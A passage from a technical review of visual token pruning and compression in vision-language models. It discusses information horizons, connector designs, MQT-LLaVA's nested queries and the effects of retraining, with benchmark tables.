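One possible explanation is that LLaVA's question positions must take in image information before the final position can read it. InternVL2's apologetic responses would also fit this explanation. Another possibility is that the chat format matters. Salazar and colleagues left the role markers and other special tokens around the question unblocked, so image information could still pass through them. These markers differ between the models, and those in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 may carry image information more effectively.

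LLaVA's other knockout results should be interpreted with care because the model often failed the task before any path was blocked, and blocking a path can't remove an ability the model doesn't have. On relative position with shapes, it scored 28.5%, compared with 24.8% without an image.

### The depth at which visual tokens lose their value

For pruning, the practical question is when the model can do without visual tokens altogether. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, measure the information in visual token k at layer i as

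I_i(k) = p_k − p_text.

To get p_k, they delete every visual token except k at layer i and record the probability of the first token of the correct answer. To get p_text, they delete k as well. If p_k is 0.62 and p_text is 0.50, the token's information is the difference, 0.12. This measures what a token adds to the image content already in the text tokens, so it should shrink as more of that content reaches them.

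Wu and colleagues also removed one token at a time from the full set. The probability often barely changed, which they attribute to redundancy among the remaining tokens. Measuring each token alone avoids this problem, but it misses tokens that help only in combination.

Keeping only the most informative quarter of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens at layer 10 raised its MME score 27.8% above the unpruned model's. No practical selector could match this, because the tokens were ranked by how strongly they favour the correct answer. This ranking partly reveals the answer, especially on yes-or-no questions.

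In deeper layers, the information became more even across tokens and then fell to nearly zero. Wu and colleagues call the layer where it reaches nearly zero the information horizon, and they check it by deleting all visual tokens at each layer in turn. The table gives the approximate layer from which deletion no longer lowered test scores. The general tests are MME, ScienceQA and POPE, and the reading tests include TextVQA and OCRBench.

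| Model | Connector | Layers | General questions | Reading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | one-to-one | 32 | 15–16 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | patch merger | 28 | 20 | 27 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | pixel shuffle | 36 | 20 | 34 |

For general questions, the horizon lies about 50% of the way through the layers in LLaVA, 71% in Qwen2.5-VL and 56% in InternVL3.5. For reading text, it lies at 75%, 96% and 94%, respectively. Dropping all visual tokens at the horizon would let half of LLaVA's layers run without them on general questions, but only one layer of Qwen2.5-VL when it reads text.

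A pruning experiment on TextVQA shows the same contrast. Wu and colleagues removed about half of Qwen2.5-VL's visual tokens before the language model. The model scored 75.8 when they then removed the rest at layer 26, and 82.8 when they instead kept a random quarter of the original tokens from layer 25 onward. LLaVA scored 56.0 when they removed all visual tokens at layer 21, and 55.9 when they kept 7% from layer 20 onward.

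At that depth, Qwen2.5-VL needed some visual tokens but apparently not any particular ones. The letters' content may have spread across many tokens, or the last layers may work badly when the image tokens are removed partway through. Replacing the tokens with those of a different image at layer 26 would distinguish these explanations. If the answers changed to match the other image, the model was still reading text from the visual tokens there.

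These results also explain why selectors lose their advantage over random deletion in deep layers, where all visual tokens carry little information and choosing between them achieves little. With 90% of LLaVA's tokens removed, none of the methods tested beat random deletion from about layer 16 onward. On Qwen2.5-VL, random deletion matched the selectors from layer 21 on MME and layer 24 on TextVQA.

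Deletion can show that a model no longer needs the visual tokens, but not that it has stopped reading them. In Qwen3-VL, patching the visual tokens at layers throughout the network could change the name the model gave an object, which suggests that the model normally reads them even in late layers. Deleting them in those layers might still do no harm, because the question tokens already hold a copy of their information. The horizon therefore marks the point where the model can do without the visual tokens, which may come before the point where it stops using them.

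### Attention peaks and the choice of pruning layer

Pruning methods have begun to choose their pruning layers separately for each model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Image Visual Token Pruning in Large Visual Language Models*, measured how much attention goes to the image at each layer when a model produces its first word. In the LLaVA series, it was highest in the early layers. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, it was equally high in middle and deep layers. Each model's pattern stayed much the same across inputs.

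The pruning method AVTP ranks the layers by total attention to visual tokens on 400 sample questions and prunes at the highest-ranked ones. These were layer 1 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, layers 1, 14 and 19 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and layers 1, 19 and 25 for InternVL3.5-8B. At those layers, it scores tokens by how much their hidden states have changed since the previous pruning step, so it doesn't need attention weights while running.

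Choosing the layers this way helped modestly. With half of the tokens kept at the end, Qwen3-VL scored 1.3 to 2.7 points higher on three multi-image benchmarks than it did with a fixed set of layers (3, 17 and 22), and InternVL3.5 scored 0.3 to 1.1 points higher. Pruning Qwen3-VL only at layer 1 gave the lowest scores on three of five benchmarks, but this result is hard to interpret because pruning in stages keeps more tokens until the last cut. Pruning at layers 1, 17 and 26, two of which attend little to the image, is a better control. It makes the second and third cuts later than pruning at layers 1, 14 and 19 does, so it should preserve more, yet it scored lower.

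High attention in deep layers doesn't prove that the image is still needed there. In InternVL3.5-8B, layer 25 was among the three layers with the highest attention on samples that included POPE and ScienceQA. Yet Wu and colleagues found that removing all visual tokens from about layer 20 onward had little effect on the model's performance on those two tests. Much of the attention at layer 25 may therefore go to tokens that add nothing new. Wu and colleagues also show this mismatch in a photograph of giraffes, where the informative tokens were on the animals but the model attended mainly to the grass.

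### Is the connector the cause?

LLaVA, which has a one-to-one projector, attends to the image early and has an early horizon, while the merging models mostly have later horizons. Merging could plausibly delay reading, because the language model may need several layers to separate a letter from the other content of a merged token. It could also plausibly speed up reading, because fewer tokens with less repetition might take fewer layers to process.

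Models that merge visual tokens differ in how deep into the language model they read them. On general questions, InternVL3.5's horizon is closer to LLaVA's than to Qwen2.5-VL's. For descriptions, InternVL2-76B had extracted nearly all the visual information it needed by the middle of its layers, while LLaVA-1.5-7B needed the first 20 of its 32 layers (63%). If merging alone pushed reading deeper, InternVL2 should have needed a larger share of its layers than LLaVA. However, InternVL2 is a far larger model, and its size could hide an effect of the connector.

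Wu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to visual ability, which they didn't vary separately from the connector. LLaVA-1.5's low resolution keeps it from reading much small print at any layer. The text questions it does answer probably involve larger letters, which may take fewer layers to process. Qwen2.5-VL may have a later horizon for reading because it can answer harder questions. Comparing the two models only on questions that both get right would remove part of this effect.

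The language models and their training also differ. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues studied four models from the LLaVA family, including higher-resolution LLaVA-NeXT versions, one of them built on Llama 3 instead of Vicuna. All four showed similar stages, so changing the language model and raising the resolution didn't remove the pattern. The connector could still affect it, but so could LLaVA's training data, which is similar across the family.

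Qwen3-VL's DeepStack design takes features from several depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the visual tokens in several early layers of the language model. A token deleted at layer 1 never receives the later additions. In patching experiments, if a researcher swaps the visual tokens before the last addition, the remaining additions mix in the original image's features unless the researcher replaces those too. Late reading in Qwen3-VL could partly reflect these repeated additions, which are separate from the merging of four image patches into one.

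### A test that would isolate the connector

A controlled comparison would train four models with the same vision encoder, language model, data and number of steps. Three would use 336 × 336 images. The first would pass all 576 patch features to the language model, the second would merge them into 144 tokens, and the third would use a resampler with 144 queries. The fourth would use the one-to-one projector on 168 × 168 images, which also gives 144 tokens. Comparing the second and fourth models would help separate the effect of merging from the effect of a shorter sequence, though the smaller images also contain less detail.

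The researchers would then select questions that every version answers correctly, delete all visual tokens at each layer in turn, and repeat the knockout and patching tests with identical prompts. They would also train each version more than once to measure how far the horizon moves by chance. If the horizon shifted consistently with the connector, and by more than it did between repeated runs, the connector would be the likely cause. The models that Yao and colleagues trained for *DeCo* come close to this design, since they differ only in the connector.

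Such a test would also provide evidence on learned queries, which none of these five studies covers. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues cite an earlier causal tracing tool for BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, but BLIP has no Q-Former. In FastV's results on InstructBLIP-13B, pruning half of the query tokens after layer 5 of 40 avoided most of the performance loss caused by pruning them after layer 2, which suggests that those tokens were nearly dispensable by layer 5. The results don't show after which layer all the query tokens could be removed.

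Most of the interventions would also work on query tokens. Deletion and knockout require only the tokens' positions in the sequence, and patching works as long as the researcher swaps the whole set. Swapping a single query would be hard to interpret, because the same query may represent different things in the two images. Separating object patches from background patches revealed LLaVA's two stages. Query tokens would need a substitute for this separation, such as grouping them by how much of their cross-attention falls on the object.

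## Training models to work with fewer compressed tokens

The pruning tests on learned-query connectors all removed tokens from models that were already trained. BLIP-2 lost 15% of its accuracy when half of its 32 tokens were removed, but it had never been trained to work with 16. Its Q-Former had learned to spread each image over all 32 tokens. Accuracy might have dropped less if the Q-Former had learned to put the most useful content in the first 16.

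### MQT-LLaVA's ordered queries

Hu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Matryoshka Query Transformer for Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a connector so the model can work with fewer compressed tokens. Their model, MQT-LLaVA, is LLaVA-1.5-7B with the MLP replaced by a single cross-attention layer and 256 learned queries. It is named after Russian nesting dolls because each smaller set of tokens is contained in every larger one.

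All 256 queries take part in the first stage of training, which adjusts only the connector. In the second stage, which also trains the language model, each step picks a random even number m between 2 and 256 and uses only the first m queries. The step minimises

L(LM(Q(z₁, …, z_m; G), q), y),

where z₁ to z_m are the queries, G the patch features, Q the connector, LM the language model, q the question, y the correct answer and L the usual loss for predicting text.

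If every even number of queries is equally likely, queries 1 and 2 are used in every training step, query 64 in 76% of steps and query 256 in fewer than 1%. The model often has to answer from the early queries alone, so training concentrates the most widely useful content in them. A user who wants 64 tokens can keep the first 64 without a selector.

When Hu and colleagues picked m, the number of tokens used in each training step, only from powers of two, the average score with all 256 tokens fell from 59.4 to 57.3. They conclude that compressing in small increments works better. Another possible reason for the drop is that queries 129 to 256 then take part in only one training step in eight, compared with about one in four under the original scheme.

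### Which tasks lose accuracy first

The table gives scores for eight of the eleven benchmarks and the average over all eleven. MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench ask for free-form answers.

| Benchmark | 256 tokens | 64 tokens | 16 tokens | 2 tokens | Share kept with 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 67.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 65.0 | 96% |
| MMMU | 34.8 | 34.4 | 33.6 | 32.5 | 93% |
| POPE | 84.4 | 83.6 | 80.8 | 74.5 | 88% |
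| MMBench | 64.3 | 63.5 | 61.9 | 54.4 | 85% |
| GQA | 61.6 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 50.8 | 82% |
| VQAv2 | 76.8 | 75.3 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 79% |
| MM-Vet | 29.8 | 28.9 | 25.3 | 19.5 | 65% |
| LLaVA-Bench | 64.6 | 59.4 | 55.2 | 41.7 | 65% |
| Average of eleven | 59.4 | 58.3 | 56.1 | 49.0 | 82% |

The LLaVA-Bench score falls first, by 8% at 64 tokens. Scores on exam-style questions barely drop even with two tokens, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the language model doing most of the reasoning. They don't report scores without an image, so it isn't clear how much those two tokens contribute. On some tests, the score drops sharply only below a certain number of tokens. On MME's cognition questions, for example, it is 353.6 with all 256 tokens, 349.3 with 16 and 268.9 with two.

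None of the eleven benchmarks mainly tests reading text in images. *QMoP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports TextVQA scores for MQT-LLaVA of 52.6 with 144 tokens and 51.6 with 64, compared with 58.2 for LLaVA-1.5. Three other scores in its 144-token row match Hu and colleagues' results for 256 tokens, so the 52.6 may also be for 256 tokens. Either way, most of the drop from LLaVA-1.5's score occurs before the cut to 64 tokens, which lowers the score by only one more point.

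### The missing comparison

Hu and colleagues also trained a version that always used all 256 queries. It averaged 58.8, slightly below MQT-LLaVA's 59.4 and LLaVA-1.5's 59.2. Training with random cuts therefore didn't hurt performance with all 256 queries.

Testing whether the special training helped at shorter lengths would require cutting the fixed model to 64 tokens without retraining it. The paper's text and tables don't report this test. If the fixed model also scored about 58 with 64 of its tokens, its tokens would already have been redundant, and the special training would have added little. If it scored 45, the training would be the main reason the specially trained model did well with 64 tokens.

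Qwen-VL-Chat allows a rough comparison with MQT-LLaVA because it also has 256 query tokens but was never trained with fewer. When FastV reduced its tokens, Qwen-VL-Chat kept 96.4% of its performance with 64 tokens and 90.1% with 26. MQT-LLaVA keeps 98.1% with 64 and 94.4% with 16. Training with fewer tokens seems to help a little at 64 tokens and more below that, but the two models were evaluated on different benchmarks, and FastV runs all the tokens through two layers before deleting any.

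### Dropping and merging after retraining

Retraining can also adapt a finished model to pruning. In their experiments, Yin and colleagues paired one method that drops tokens with one that merges them at each of three places in the model. The pruning rules stayed fixed during training, and the remaining tokens kept their original positions. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an average of 10% of its tokens left. Results are shown as percentages of the original unpruned model's scores, averaged over general questions, reasoning, reading text and locating objects.

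| Place | Method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | SAINT (drops) | 48.1 | 80.3 |
| | ToMe (merges) | 48.4 | 78.9 |
| Connector | DivPrune (drops) | 66.2 | 89.6 |
| | AIM (merges) | 63.9 | 89.5 |
| Language model | PDrop (drops) | 44.1 | 64.7 |
| | PACT (merges) | 56.1 | 77.2 |

Yin and colleagues write that, without retraining, merging tokens often has a clear advantage over dropping them, and that retraining largely removes this advantage at the encoder and connector. However, their own scores for those two places show almost no advantage even before retraining. Inside the language model, merging is 12 points ahead before retraining and 12.5 points ahead afterwards. They conclude that merging preserves evidence that dropping permanently discards.

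That explanation is plausible, but PDrop and PACT also differ in how they choose tokens and when they remove them. The timing could matter a great deal. If the first two of Qwen2.5-VL's 28 layers process every token, the other 26 can keep only about 3% each to meet a 10% average over all layers. This would remove tokens while Qwen2.5-VL still needs them, especially for reading. It could also explain why pruning at the connector works better than pruning in the language model at the same average.

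Yin and colleagues compared four versions of each language-model setting to separate the effect of adaptation from that of extra training data. With PACT at 10%, the original model scored 56.1. A model retrained without pruning and then pruned scored 62.0, so the data alone added 5.9 points. A model retrained with pruning scored 77.2, so adaptation added another 15.2. The model retrained without pruning scored 102.4 when it kept all its tokens, 25.2 points more than the model retrained with pruning. Yin and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to lost information, but it also includes errors from poor token selection, and perhaps some that longer training would repair.

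Recovery also depends on whether the retraining data includes the task. When AIM kept 10% of the tokens at the connector, retraining on the full data raised the score for locating objects on RefCOCO from 17.6 to 73.1, compared with 88.2 for the original unpruned model. When the training data contained no examples of locating objects, the score was 8.7. Because the same number of tokens produced such different scores, a low score for a pruned model doesn't show that the location information is gone.

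Unlike MQT-LLaVA, each of these models was trained for a single token budget. Training for a small budget carries over better to a larger one than the reverse. A PACT model trained to keep 10% of its tokens scored 95.8 when it kept 40%, compared with 99.7 for a model trained at 40%. The model trained at 40% scored 71.0 when it kept 10%, compared with 77.2 for the model trained at 10%.

### Dividing a budget between the stages

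The time saved also depends on where tokens are removed. On an NVIDIA A100, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 213 milliseconds to produce the first word of its answer. The vision encoder took 120 milliseconds of that, the language model 85, and the connector less than one. The encoder took longer than the language model because it processes four patches for every merged token.

The next table compares retrained models that prune tokens in one or more places, merging them with ToMe in the encoder, AIM in the connector and PACT in the language model.

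| Tokens kept at each stage | General questions and reasoning | All four task groups | Time to first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| all, not retrained | 100.0 | 100.0 | 213.1 ms |
| encoder 40% | 101.2 | 92.5 | 144.1 ms |
| connector 10% | 101.5 | 89.5 | 154.5 ms |
| encoder 70%, connector 10% | 100.2 | 85.3 | 138.6 ms |
| encoder 80%, connector 10%, language model 70% | 100.2 | 85.4 | 152.5 ms |
| connector 10%, language model 50% | 100.7 | 87.3 | 158.7 ms |

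Keeping 10% at the connector cuts the language model's time from 85 to 25 milliseconds but leaves the encoder's time unchanged. Pruning further inside the language model then makes the whole system slower. Yin and colleagues estimate the language model's time as

15.9 + 0.067N milliseconds,

where N is the number of tokens it receives. With about 116 tokens left, only 8 milliseconds still depend on length, and the pruning step costs more than it saves.

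They recommend light pruning in the encoder and heavy pruning at the connector, the fastest combination that meets their quality limits. Pruning only the encoder looks like a better compromise for many uses, since it takes 5.5 milliseconds longer but scores 7.2 points higher across the four groups.

The scores for general questions and reasoning also understate the loss from pruning, because they compare a retrained model with one that had no extra training. When Yin and colleagues retrained the language model without pruning, it scored 106.0 on the same measure, so a score of about 100 with pruning is a loss of almost 6%.

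### A merger that discounts repetition

Better connectors could make stronger compression less costly in the first place. Yang and colleagues replaced the usual MLP merger with one that treats each block of patches as a small regression problem. If x_t is the feature of patch t, the merger finds the vector h that minimises

Σ_t (k_t · h − v_t)² + hᵀDh.

Here k_t is x_t scaled to length 1, v_t is a number computed from x_t with a learned vector, and D is a learned diagonal matrix that penalizes large values in h. The solution has a closed form, so the model computes it directly. A small MLP then maps h to the language model's width.

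This method reduces the influence of repeated content. In the earlier block, three sky patches have the feature (1, 0) and one bird patch has (0, 1). Averaging them gives (0.75, 0.25), so the bird has a third of the sky's weight. If every v_t is 1 and D is the identity matrix, regression gives (0.75, 0.5), and the bird has two thirds of the sky's weight. The second and third sky patches add little because the first already accounts for most of what they would contribute.

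Yang and colleagues trained each merger with Qwen3-VL's vision encoder and a 4-billion-parameter language model. The regression scores below are for a version that also uses a small convolution to draw on neighbouring patches. The reading column averages scores on OCRBench, ChartQA and InfoVQA, which asks about infographics.

| Merger | Patches per token | Average of ten tests | Reading tests | Other seven tests |
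|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 4 | 54.9 | 58.4 | 53.5 |
| Regression | 4 | 56.0 | 60.2 | 54.2 |
| MLP | 9 | 52.3 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| Regression | 9 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 54.5 |

With nine patches per token, the regression merger averages 54.85, almost the same as the standard MLP merger's 54.93 with four, while using 55.6% fewer tokens. It scores 2.8 points lower on reading, but gains on the other tests nearly offset this. It still recovers about 60% of the reading loss that the MLP merger shows when going from four patches to nine. Part of the regression merger's advantage comes from its convolution, without which it averages 54.30.

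### A trained resampler against token selection

Researchers can compare a resampler and a pruning method directly by having both deliver the same number of tokens. In *Supplementary Material for METEOR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues did this in a model with several vision encoders, using each method to reduce 1,193 tokens to 576. The averages below cover ten benchmarks. OCRBench is scored out of 1,000, so its score is divided by ten. DocVQA consists of questions about scanned documents.

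| Method | Average | GQA | TextVQA | DocVQA | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 1,193 tokens | 68.0 | 64.4 | 71.3 | 72.2 | 513 |
| pruning across encoders | 68.0 | 64.3 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 521 |
| pruning within each encoder | 66.4 | 63.6 | 68.3 | 66.2 | 502 |
| MLP | 63.2 | 63.2 | 67.8 | 54.7 | 410 |
| pixel shuffle | 63.0 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 53.4 | 400 |
| random pruning | 60.1 | 63.3 | 60.9 | 43.0 | 432 |
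| resampler | 59.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 48.1 | 348 |

The resampler's average score is slightly lower than random pruning's, and on DocVQA it scores 24 points lower than the best pruning method. Part of that method's success is specific to models with several encoders. The encoders process the same picture, so some of their tokens are duplicates, which the method removes. A model with one encoder doesn't have this kind of repetition.

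The supplement also doesn't describe the resampler's size or training in detail. Learned queries do poorly after modest training, as the Q-Former in *DeCo* did, so this result may reflect the resampler's training more than a weakness of resamplers in general.

*QMoP* reports less one-sided results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. At 64 tokens, MQT-LLaVA scores 60.0 on GQA, and FasterVLM, which keeps the tokens with the most [CLS] attention, scores 55.0. On TextVQA, FasterVLM leads by 56.0 to 51.6. Query tokens like MQT-LLaVA's can summarise the whole scene, while a selector like FasterVLM can keep the original tokens for a line of text.

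Li and colleagues combine the approaches in their own connector, which has pooling, resampling and pruning branches. A small router network weights each branch based on a summary of the image and of the question. With 144 tokens, this connector reaches 100.7% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance across ten benchmarks.

The router seems to help. On a test of about 1,000 questions that Li and colleagues compiled, all three branches together scored 61.8 with the router and 60.2 without it. Pruning alone scored 60.3, and LLaVA-1.5 with all of its tokens scored 61.0. These differences are only a dozen or so questions.

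### Regions of varying size

Spatial merging gives a blank margin as many tokens as a paragraph of the same size. *RVLM* (Khosla, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead groups patches by image content. It first divides the image into connected regions of similar colour, using an older segmentation method that needs no training. It then assigns each patch to one region and pools up to 16 patches from the same region into each token, so larger regions receive several tokens.

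Khosla and colleagues also trained a model on the same data with fixed blocks of patches. Over 35 tasks, the region model scored 83.4 with an average of 773 tokens, and the fixed-block model scored 82.8 with 985. The region model did better on segmentation, in which a model outlines an object (71.2 against 69.9), and on estimating depth (85.4 against 83.5). It did worse with very small details, scoring 74.3 against 79.2 on InfoVQA and 26.0 against 29.3 on ScreenSpot Pro, in which a model points to items on a computer screen. They found that thin text sometimes disappeared into the region around it.

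They then pruned the fixed-block model with FastV, ToMe and VisionZip, giving each method as many tokens per image as the region model used. All three did about as well as the region model on questions about images but much worse on pointing, segmentation and depth.

This comparison favours the region model because it trained with its regions, while the fixed-block model never trained with pruning. The pointing method also puts pruning at a disadvantage, because these models first select a visual token, then one of its patches, and then a spot inside that patch. If pruning has deleted the token for a location, the model can't select that location even if other tokens carry information about it. Yin and colleagues' RefCOCO results suggest that retraining could recover part of such a loss.

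The region model also has access to more visual information than its token count suggests. It keeps the original patch features alongside the pooled tokens and can use them for pointing and segmentation. Substituting region tokens without adapting the design to them lowered the score on the pointing test PixMo-Point from 84.4 to 10.0. The final, adapted design raised it to 86.6.

### What retraining reveals about the original tokens

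A model may work with fewer visual tokens after retraining even if none of its original tokens was redundant. Suppose a connector turns a street sign into four tokens, with one word in each. Deleting any of them loses a word. A connector retrained to produce two tokens can learn to put two words in each, so the model may still read the whole sign.

The same reasoning applies to MQT-LLaVA, the regression merger and the region model, because training shaped the tokens in all three. It also applies to Yin and colleagues' results for the encoder and connector, where they retrained the whole model. In one RefCOCO example, the same pruning rules kept different tokens after retraining, with more of them on the target object.

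Their results for pruning inside the language model come closer to testing the original tokens, because the encoder and connector stayed frozen. PACT gained 15.2 points from adaptation while the language model received the same visual tokens as before. However, the language model's early layers were also trained, and they could have learned to copy content out of tokens before PACT removed them.

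A cleaner test would start with the fixed 256-query version of MQT-LLaVA. Researchers would delete 192 randomly chosen tokens before they reach the language model and measure the drop in performance. They would then retrain only the language model on the remaining 64 tokens, using the same 64 queries for every image. Any image detail the model recovered would have to come from those 64 tokens, so the deleted tokens must have repeated it. Finally, they would retrain the connector as well. Any further recovery would show that the connector had learned to fit more of the image into 64 tokens. A control model, retrained on the same data with all 256 tokens, would show how much of each gain came from the extra training alone.
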